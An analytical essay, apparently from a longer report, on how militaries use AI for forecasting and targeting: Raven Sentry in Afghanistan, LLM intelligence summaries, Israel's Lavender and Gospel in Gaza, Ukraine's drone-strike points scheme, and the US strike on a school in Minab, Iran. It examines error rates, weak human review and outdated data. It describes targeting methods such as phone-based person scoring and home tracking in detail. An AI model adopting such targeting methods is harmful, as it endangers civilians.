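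Raven Sentry used unclassified data, including news reports, social media posts, commercial satellite images and records of earlier attacks. One simple pattern was that attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon gave less than 30 per cent of its full light and there was no rain. Some insurgents also attacked the same places at the same time of year as fighters had during the Soviet occupation in the 1980s. Terrain and weather limit what insurgents can do, so these patterns may last longer than most enemy habits.

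By October 2020, Raven Sentry had reached a claimed accuracy of 70 per cent. According to *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (The Economist, 2024), this meant that when the program put the likelihood of an attack at 80 to 90 per cent, its highest rating, an attack followed 70 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore the precision of the program's strongest warnings, and does not show how many attacks came without a warning. It also means the program was overconfident, since at least 80 per cent of those warnings should have come true.

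Whether 70 per cent is impressive depends on what counted as a hit. Suppose insurgents attack somewhere in a district on 8 per cent of days, at random. A warning covering the next two days would come true 15 per cent of the time by chance, and one covering the next fortnight 69 per cent of the time. Widening the area would also make a chance hit more likely. To judge Raven Sentry, an outsider would need to know the area and period each warning covered, how serious an attack had to be to count and how often attacks happened there anyway.

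The number of warnings matters too. If the 70 per cent came from 14 hits in 20 warnings, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. With 140 hits in 200, the range would narrow to 63 to 76 per cent.

Spahr says the main difference between the program and human analysts was speed. This advantage is believable and useful, because a small staff cannot read every local report. But Spahr was close to the project, and a fair test would have had analysts and the program forecast the same attacks without seeing each other's answers.

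There was little time for such a test, because the coalition left Afghanistan in August 2021, ten months after the program reached the claimed accuracy, and work on it ended. Conditions also kept changing, as the Taliban signed an agreement with the United States in February 2020 and launched a general offensive against the Afghan government in 2021. More frequent attacks would have raised the program's precision even if the software had not improved. The Taliban also had little time to learn what the program looked for and feed it false signs, as Spahr expects future enemies to do.

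The same warning could be strong enough to justify one decision and much too weak to justify another. If there is a 70 per cent chance of an attack on a town, a commander should reinforce it as long as a needless reinforcement is less than 2.3 times as bad as leaving the town unprepared. That is usually the case, since soldiers sent needlessly lose only some sleep. The same warning would not justify bombing a suspected assembly point, because 70 per cent is far below the 95 per cent threshold in the earlier example.

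### Summaries by language models

The US military also uses language models to help write intelligence. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes American marines in the Pacific using these models to translate and summarise foreign news and to help draft daily and weekly intelligence reports. By 2026, analysts were also using models to write summaries from Maven's images, according to the former officials cited earlier.

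Much of the public evidence on errors in such summaries comes from outside the military. Journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 per cent. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to current military error rates, because the study tested public chatbots that search the web rather than military systems that work from a fixed set of reports, and newer models may do better. But they do show that a model can get facts right without sourcing them correctly.

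Models can also drop the qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one. The odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

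In intelligence, a summary that omits an analyst's uncertainty could change a decision. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If an analyst writes that a convoy is likely to be carrying missiles and a summary leaves out "likely", the officer reading it no longer has the information needed to apply any probability threshold.

Losing track of sources does similar damage. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy is preparing an attack. An informant has an 80 per cent chance of reporting an attack if one is coming and a 20 per cent chance if not. One such report raises the probability of an attack to 31 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 88 per cent. If all three trace back to the same informant, the probability is still 31 per cent. The summary "multiple reports indicate an attack" fits both situations, just as two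 Patriot batteries with the same fault could appear to confirm each other.

An analyst can check a summary against the original reports, but rereading them all saves no time, and checking only a sample of summaries can miss many errors. If 5 per cent of summaries contain a serious error, an analyst who checks ten at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding none. Linking each sentence to its source would make checking faster, though the analyst would still have to open the links. The links also would not help the analyst notice an important report that the model had left out.

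Software could instead challenge what analysts write. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American research programme to build software that tests analysts' conclusions and helps them improve their arguments. An analyst can reject a bad objection, whereas a commander who receives a bad summary may have nothing to compare it with. But an analyst who gets too many bad objections will stop reading them, as the crew of the Navy ship did with its maintenance prompts.

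### When a warning prompts action

A warning that helps prevent an attack can look like a false alarm. For example, insurgents may see the reinforcements in a town and stay away. The same problem arises in maintenance when crews replace a part before it fails.

Suppose software warns of attacks on 100 different towns, and 70 of them would be attacked if nobody acted. Commanders reinforce half of the towns, chosen at random, and the reinforcements deter 21 of the 35 attacks planned there, or 60 per cent. All 35 attacks planned against the other towns go ahead. Only 49 of the 100 warnings are therefore followed by an attack, and the software's precision appears to have fallen from 70 to 49 per cent because commanders used its warnings well.

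Retraining the software on this record may make it worse, because it will give less weight to signs of an attack that were often followed by a quiet week. Commanders will then receive fewer warnings and send fewer reinforcements, and more attacks will succeed. The error may then correct itself, but only after people have died.

Acting on a warning can also make it look more accurate than it was. If a commander sends a patrol to a village because of a warning and someone shoots at the patrol, the staff may record the attack as correctly predicted, even though there would have been no shooting without the patrol.

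Maintenance crews face a milder version of the same problem. If a mechanic removes a gearbox after 300 flying hours, engineers know only that it would have lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such a record censored, and standard methods can use it if the removal had nothing to do with how close the part was to failure. But mechanics who follow the software's prompts remove the parts that seem closest to failure, so the remaining records can make parts look more durable than they are. A visible crack confirms damage but doesn't show how many hours the part had left, so the Army can say only that its Apache gearbox might have failed within hours. Engineers can test the predictions by running some of the removed gearboxes on a rig until they fail.

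Analysts cannot recreate an insurgent attack to test a warning, but commanders can still preserve some evidence of whether the warning was right. At a minimum, they should record what they did after each warning, so that analysts do not assume a warning was false when the response may have prevented the attack. A captured weapons store or a prisoner's account may show that an attack was planned, though prisoners can lie and many planned attacks leave no trace.

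In the invented example, the attack rate in the unreinforced towns (35 attacks in 50 towns, or 70 per cent) is the right answer only because commanders chose at random which towns to reinforce. In practice they would reinforce the towns that seemed most threatened, and the rest would have suffered fewer attacks anyway. When several towns seem equally threatened and there are troops for only half, commanders could draw lots, though most would dislike explaining this to the towns left out. The same number of towns would receive protection, and over time the staff would learn how often the warnings were right and how much the reinforcements helped.

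## Targeting people in Gaza

Israeli officers have used software to help find people to bomb in Gaza, where an error can kill a man and everyone in his house. By comparison, a false warning that leads a commander to reinforce a town usually does little harm. The officers were looking for members of armed groups, but membership is hard to define and often impossible to confirm afterwards.

On 7 October 2023, attackers led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. In the bombing campaign that followed, the Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to find people and another called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find buildings. Most public details about the programs come from anonymous Israeli officers who spoke to journalists. The military disputes much of their account, and outsiders have managed to check only parts of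 it.

### From a phone number to a target

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. According to the officers, the list peaked at about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior fighters.

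Human Rights Watch (2024) learned more about the method from a lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. The lecture described a tool that used positive-unlabeled learning, and Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Developers would normally train a program on confirmed examples of both fighters and civilians. In positive-unlabeled learning, they label only the people the military already suspects, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It looks for traits the suspects share, then searches for those traits in everyone else.

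The method can work if the people on the first list are typical of the people the military wants to find. That seems doubtful here, because a senior officer, identified by +972 as B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war. Another source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A program trained on civil defence workers' phone calls will tend to flag other civil defence workers.

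The signs of membership were also indirect. A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 cited people familiar with Lavender who said a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number. In October 2023, the military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Moving house and borrowing a relative's phone, which might have been unusual in peacetime, then became ordinary. The war itself had caused a severe distribution shift.

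Gospel combines the results of many smaller programs that search satellite images, intercepted messages and other data for possible military sites. One looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Analysts vet the suggestions, and a senior officer adds the ones they approve to a "target bank".

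Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was describing the May 2021 operation and counting proposed targets, not strikes. Buried rockets are a relatively clear category, but Gospel reportedly also identified fighters' family homes and civilian buildings that the military attacked to put pressure on Hamas. People decided that such buildings count as targets, however accurately the software finds them.

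Other software linked each person on Lavender's list to a home. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted officers when that person's phone appeared to arrive there, so that the air force could bomb the house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it worked.

### What officers checked

B. told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior fighter and handled dozens a day. He listened to a voice to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This would catch a woman the program had flagged by mistake, but not a male teacher or a fighter's brother. A separate check estimated how many civilians the strike might kill.

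Other officers said vetting took much more work. According to the Post, it took between three minutes and five hours to vet a suggestion from Lavender or Gospel. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

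*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, also found that standards for confirming a man as a militant varied. Some officers did so only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

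The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives its fullest account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026). It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

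| Question | Anonymous officers | Israeli military | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Lavender produce? | Scores, and up to 37,000 suspected fighters | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of approved targets | A military lecture describes a tool that scores people |
| How closely did people check? | From a 20-second check to hours of work, depending on unit and time | An independent examination every time | No public record of individual reviews |
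| How often was it wrong? | About 10 per cent of flags | Tools reduce errors; no rate given | No independent measurement |
| How many civilians could a strike endanger? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior fighter | A separate assessment for every strike | The Times reviewed military orders and verified them with officers |

The IDF document and the anonymous officers' accounts could both be true, because the document describes the procedures officers are supposed to follow and the officers say that some units did not follow them. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. To show this, it would need to publish how often superiors overruled such analysts. The officers' accounts also leave the timing unclear. One said that mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two, but others said that the army approved automatic use of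 Lavender's list about two weeks into the war.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the study of West Point cadets, concludes in a footnote that the report that reviews lasted only seconds was "likely incorrect". It cites the Post's investigation and says that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. But the Post also quotes a person who said that at times officers only had to confirm that the target was male. The evidence therefore counts against 20-second reviews being the general rule, but supports the claim that some reviews were that superficial.

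The speed of review also seems to have been a choice. Reviewing all 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. The Post reports that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If they had done nothing else, each would have needed about 62 hours, or eight ordinary working days. They had other work, including reviewing Gospel's suggestions, and half an hour may not be enough to establish who someone is. Even so, the list was not so long that anyone had to review a name in 20 seconds. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets.

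Automation bias is a poor name for what the officers described. In the experiment on Israeli personnel, soldiers were warier of software than of human analysts. The officers in Gaza said the army had in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, which would have left a sceptical soldier little chance to act on his doubts.

### The sample behind 90 per cent

According to +972's sources, the army approved automatic use after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. Because the sample included only people Lavender had flagged, this figure measures the program's precision and does not show how many fighters it missed.

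The definition of "correct" matters much more than the size of the sample, which is a minor problem. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true precision at that moment would probably be between 86 and 93 per cent. But +972 first describes the test as one of affiliation with Hamas, and later says that the other 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated without being a fighter. If 60 of the 270 "correct" people had only such civilian ties, the sample's precision for fighters would be 70 per cent.

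The answer also depends on what evidence the staff used. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Staff who checked a name against the same outdated phone records would repeat the mistake and count the identification as correct. Six officers told the Times that the military's databases sometimes contained outdated information. Human Rights Watch says that phone location data cannot reliably show that a particular person is in a particular place.

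A strike can also go wrong after the program has identified the right man. If 90 per cent of the names are right, 90 per cent of those men still have their phones, and 90 per cent of them are still at home when the bomb falls, only 73 per cent of the strikes would hit the intended kind of target. The figures for phones and homes are invented, but the problem was real. In November 2023, a strike meant for a money changer came seven hours after the last check on him. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women.

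B. said that officers also lowered the threshold, attacking people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, of which 90 per cent were right, and officers then lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. If only half of the 17,000 new names were right, precision over the whole list would fall to 72 per cent. The original 90 per cent figure would greatly overstate precision among the new names.

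The size of Gaza's armed groups also limits how accurate Lavender's list of 37,000 names could have been. The IDF says that Hamas has "tens of thousands" of fighters. If the armed groups had 30,000 in total, no more than 81 per cent of the names could be right, even if Lavender had found every fighter in Gaza. If they had 40,000, a precision of 90 per cent would mean that Lavender had found 33,300, or about five in six. This is possible, but it would be impressive, since Israel had not been tracking junior members.

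Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. A program could wrongly flag that many even if it cleared more than 99.8 per cent of Gaza's civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. But 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the list changed constantly, the military did not attack everyone on it, and bombs aimed at one man often killed many others.

The error rate would mean little unless the military wrote down who counts as a fighter before the test began. Reviewers would then check a random sample of the people Lavender flagged at the threshold in use. They would not see the scores, and they would rely on evidence that Lavender had not used, such as captured membership records. The sample should also include some people below the threshold, so that reviewers could not assume every name was suspicious and would find some of the fighters Lavender missed. They would have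 to repeat the test whenever officers lowered the threshold or large numbers of people fled their homes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### If every name had been right

Perfect identification would have prevented only some of the civilian deaths. One officer told +972 that a typical calculation was one Hamas member and ten other people in the house, usually women and children. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 90 of the targeted men are fighters. The strikes kill 900 civilians in the fighters' houses and 110 in the other ten houses, including the ten misidentified men. If the program had made no mistakes, 900 of the 1,010 civilians would still have died.

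A stricter rule would have saved far more civilians. If officers had bombed the same number of men with the same error rate, but only when no more than two other people were at home, at most 210 civilians would have died. Officers would also have had fewer chances to strike, which would have lowered the number further. Better identification matters most when the rules are strict. If the men had always been alone, mistaken identity would have caused all ten civilian deaths.

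Kingsley provides strong evidence that the Israeli military loosened its rules on endangering civilians. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the military removed that limit two days later. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, but said its methods remained lawful.

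The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, helps separate the effect of Israel's targeting rules from that of its software. In 2014, Israeli officers telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before they destroyed his house, and nobody died. In October 2023, they gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and killed him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so mistaken identity cannot explain the difference. The case shows how much a change of rules could matter, though one case cannot show how often this happened.

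Officers often relied on another crude model to estimate how many people were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level. If phone use had fallen by three-quarters, officers assumed that three-quarters of the residents of every building had left. For a building that once held 40 people, the estimate would be ten. But if half of the people who stayed had no power for their phones, the true number would be 20, and it could be higher if relatives from elsewhere had moved in. A limit of 20 civilians offers little protection when the estimate can be this inaccurate.

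Human Rights Watch found independent support for this description in May 2024, in the source code of an Israeli military website. The data there, apparently published by mistake, also divided Gaza into 620 blocks, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Two American officials said that American special operations officers had warned Israel since November 2023 that its estimates were dangerously inaccurate. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even in reviews after a strike, so it could hardly find out how wrong the model was.

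### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

The Israeli military told the Post that, if anything, its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This is plausible for some tasks. A program that detects disturbed soil over a buried rocket may spare a neighbouring field, and RUSI's commentary accepts that software could in theory help analysts build a more accurate picture of a target. B. defended Lavender because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, argued that finding enemy weapons faster would shorten the war and so reduce casualties.

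None of them offered a comparison with similar strikes that officers had planned without the software. An internal audit found that some of the military's programs misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and a program could not tell when people meant the fruit. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who favours military AI, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not the quality.

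Software can also make strikes more precise while increasing total civilian deaths, if it lets an army carry out many more strikes. For example, if it halves the average number of civilians killed per strike but allows five times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise to two and a half times the old total. Supporters could truthfully say that strikes had become more precise, even though critics would be right that the software had made the war deadlier.

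Shereshevsky considers this danger more serious than either bias. Destruction can grow even if every target is lawful, because the army no longer runs short of targets. In his May 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he also describes a stricter rule for attacks that use such software, a remedy he has explored with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The rule might presume an attack unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or permit such attacks only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that this could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

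Events in Gaza support part of the argument about scale. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its target bank within days, and the Post's sources said that Gospel refilled it and let the bombing continue without a pause. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite official figures of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days. An officer told +972 that if one strike fell through, his team moved to the next because another 36,000 people were waiting. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) makes a more political version of the argument, in which AI also gave mass bombing the appearance of thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

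But the software alone was not enough to cause destruction on this scale. Israel had already used Gospel and an early target-scoring tool in the 11-day war of May 2021, when, according to one commander, data science helped it hit 450 targets. That count may not cover the same things as the 15,000, but the difference is large. The biggest change by October 2023 was in what commanders wanted and allowed. Without the software, they might have run out of targets and slowed down, or bombed whole districts on weaker information.

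### Records that could settle it

Each account points to a different cause, and a different set of records could test it.

| Account | What it blames | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| +972's officers | Oversight: checks too brief to catch mistakes | What reviewers opened, how long they spent and how many names they rejected |
| Human Rights Watch | Data, and unclear criteria for membership | The training data, the definition of a fighter and the sample behind the 90 per cent |
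| Kingsley | Stakes: commanders accepted far more civilian deaths, on poor estimates | Dated orders, with expected and actual deaths for each strike |
| Shereshevsky | The number of targets, even if each decision is sound | How staff found each target, and whether they could have found it without software |
| Israeli military | Hamas for hiding among civilians, which makes data hard to read | All of these, to show that officers followed the procedures |

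Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak attribute the problem to the system itself in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik about an analysis that found Lavender unlawful. If they are right, mistakes should be common even among names that officers reviewed for hours. If hurried review was the main cause, units that reviewed names carefully should have made far fewer mistakes than the others. The military could test this by comparing the units' error rates, but it would need evidence the reviewers had not seen.

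Changes in the rules during the war offer another way to test whether the limits on civilian deaths or the loss of human checks mattered more. B. said that the limit for a junior fighter fell from 15 civilians to five after the first week and later rose again, and Kingsley reports that the military halved its limit from November. If civilian deaths per strike fell and rose with the limit while officers used Lavender in the same way, the rules were probably the main cause. If deaths or mistaken strikes jumped when the army approved automatic use of the list, the loss of human checks would look more important. Analysts would have to allow for other changes, such as the evacuation of the north and the shortage of guided bombs.

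Some of these records may not exist. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or a person, and one doubted that the staff who wrote the reports always knew. Outsiders have some evidence of the strikes' results. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. It can often establish who died in a building, but not why Israel bombed it. If the Israeli military released its strike log, investigators could match each target and the number of civilian deaths officers had expected with the names of the people who died there.

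## Targeting equipment and buildings in Ukraine and Iran

Tanks and naval bases are easier to define as targets than members of an armed group, and a picture can often show whether a weapon hit them. Ukrainian forces film many of their strikes and can count the successes within hours. American forces had satellite images of Iran, as well as the Maven system to combine those images with other data. Yet on the first day of the 2026 war they destroyed a primary school that their database still listed as part of a naval base.

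### Ukraine's shared map

Ukraine's main system for sharing battlefield information is Delta. Volunteers began building it after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the defence ministry later took it over. It shows friendly and enemy positions on a digital map that soldiers can open on a laptop or phone. The information comes from drones, satellites and other sensors, troops, and civilians who send messages through a government chatbot. If a villager reports a tank, an analyst can look for a nearby drone and check its video before anyone fires.

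A linked program called Vezha carries live drone video to headquarters, where analysts mark what they see. The ministry's image-recognition software, Avengers, searches such video for vehicles. The ministry said in 2025 that Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. It gave no error rate with that figure, which might count the same tank more than once if it was filmed on different days.

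Developers in Ukraine also have unusually useful footage. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in 2024 that it had stored 2 million hours since 2022. The clips often show what kind of vehicle the crew attacked and whether it caught fire, whereas Project Maven had more footage but no confirmation of who the people in it were. When Russian troops change how their tanks look, for example by welding metal cages over them, developers soon get new footage and can retrain the software.

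### Points for filmed hits

Ukraine rewards units for strikes they can prove. A crew submits video of the strike, officials check it and award points, and the unit exchanges the points for drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. Killing a soldier earned 6 points at first and 12 later in the year.

Few military measures are as clear as these points. As Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory predicts, officials also use them to decide in advance how much each target is worth, which each crew would otherwise have to judge for itself. At 6 points per soldier, a tank was worth nearly seven soldiers, and at 12 points it was worth just over three. Officials can redirect thousands of crews by changing one number, but that number may be wrong for a particular stretch of the front.

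Suppose a crew has one drone left. It could attack an abandoned tank with a broken track, with a 50 per cent chance of destroying it and an expected score of 20 points. Or it could attack a soldier carrying ammunition to the front, with an 80 per cent chance of killing him and an expected score of 9.6. The tank offers about twice as many points, although the ammunition may be the greater danger to Ukrainian infantry. Soldiers told the BBC in 2025 that they had heard of units attacking vehicles that were already disabled, or claiming other units' hits.

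The scheme also sends equipment to units that already do well. A unit in a foggy forest may use mines to stop an attack and earn nothing because nobody filmed it. Supporters can reasonably reply that drones should go to crews who use them well, and that officers can inflate a written report more easily than a video.

### What video cannot confirm

Many attack drones stop transmitting video on impact, so a second drone often has to film the result. This will be harder at night or in smoke, and crews earn no points for uploading misses. The archive's labels are therefore selective, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate, and software trained on it will have few examples from the conditions in which attacks fail.

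Even a clear video can leave important facts unknown. A soldier who falls may be dead, wounded or pretending, and a burning launcher may have been a decoy. When a house collapses, the video may not show whether it held a command post or a family. The video also cannot show whether the strike slowed the Russian advance, the goal for which the points are a proxy.

Good video also does not guarantee that operators will spare civilians. In 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones around Kherson. The operators could see the people they attacked and meant to attack them, so better data would not have prevented the attacks.

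### A thousand targets in a day

American planners could not keep a small drone over every building in Iran, so they relied heavily on satellite images, intercepted signals and intelligence records that might be years old. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites sources familiar with the operations who said tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements can be true, since a person may approve a target that software proposed.

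*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the most detailed public account of the preparations. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's aims. The officials said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That is plausible, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

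The saving applies to only one part of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon has not published how long a target took to get from nomination to approval, or how much of that time people spent checking it.

The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven's development in the 18th Airborne Corps, later led US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East. He said Centcom had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets a day, and his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. Kurilla was describing his own achievement, but the first day's total makes his claim credible.

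A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long staff spent on each target, because they prepared many targets before the war and worked on several at once.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances opened. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

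The base was still less than 100 yards from the school, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* said the school served the children of IRGC Navy personnel. Even if it did, those children were civilians. United Nations investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

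American and Israeli strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026, while children were in class. Amnesty International cites the provincial governor, who said the school was hit an hour later. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs of the immediate aftermath and the rescue work.

Accounts differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. The officials in Bloomberg's investigation described two American Tomahawk cruise missiles. Just Security counts three, and reports that after the first impact the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents before the second missile hit that room. Witnesses interviewed by Drop Site News described strikes in quick succession, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A photo caption in the Fox News report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart.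 An interval of 40 minutes, unlike one of a few seconds, might have given someone time to examine the first hit and cancel the next.

The death tolls also differ. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported the first figure, from an Iranian diplomat, within days of the strike. The newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives later counts by the local prosecutor and the UN investigators.

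| Origin of the figure | Reported in | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva | Stewart and Ali | – | 150 students |
| Iranian state media | Lyngaas | – | At least 168 |
| UN and Iranian officials, by late March | Livingstone | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| UN investigators, September | Shalev | 157 | 123 |

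The figure of 168 appears both as the number of children killed and as the total number of deaths, so someone probably confused the two. The prosecutor's count and the UN count nearly agree, which makes 120 to 123 children the best-supported range. Drop Site gives the same totals as the prosecutor, so its figures may not be independent. In March, the journalist in the Fox News report objected that only Iranian government sources had supplied numbers. The UN investigation has since partly addressed that objection.

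### The record and its reviewers

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to American commanders, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, Centcom officers used this label to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence. Some American analysts had noticed that the site had changed. The Los Angeles Times reports that one logged the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

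Centcom staff entered the building into Maven as an IRGC facility, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. It then went through a review process that traditionally involves imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The public accounts do not cover what each of them looked at.

The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Hegseth had cut their teams by about 90 per cent, leaving Centcom with one specialist instead of ten, and the military had also decided not to involve them in planning. Their review was optional but had become routine in recent years. They map civilian life around targets, so they might have noticed the school, though the officials could not say whether they would have.

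Each person who did review the target may have reasoned correctly from the file. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the IRGC Navy will conclude that it is a lawful target. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the outdated label would not have uncovered the mistake. An officer estimating civilian harm will expect few children in a naval facility, and a weapons specialist will choose a missile that can destroy it. A commander then sees several favourable reviews that all depend on the same label.

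Suppose five people review each target, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any mistake that the file reveals. If the file includes a recent photograph of the playground, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all five will miss the mistake. They will all miss it if the file contains just a label and coordinates. A sixth reviewer with the same file would miss it too, but one person with a new photograph might notice it and stop the strike.

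Reviewers therefore need information from outside the record. For Minab, they could have used commercial satellite images or public maps, which already showed the change. The date of the last check on the building's use would also have helped, because an officer who sees that nobody has checked a site for ten years has a reason to ask for a new image. An analyst who finds a mistake also needs a way to correct the record for others who will use it.

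### Outdated data and the role of AI

The evidence that the data was outdated is strong. Satellite images show when the building changed, and Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that the preliminary American inquiry had reached the same conclusion. The UN investigators found that the United States had failed to update its targeting databases.

The evidence about AI is much weaker. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected the system to flag old information or inconsistencies, although it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users' expectations of a tool often come to differ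 from what the contract says.

No public evidence shows that an AI model picked out the school, ranked it above other sites or wrote a misleading summary about it. Lyngaas reported that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role, and according to Just Security, officials thought an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the error. The military could have made this mistake without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

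If the officials are right about what staff expected, the software may have contributed without recommending anything. People may have taken the lack of an alert to mean the record was sound. This would be an error of omission, which the aircraft-identification experiments could not test.

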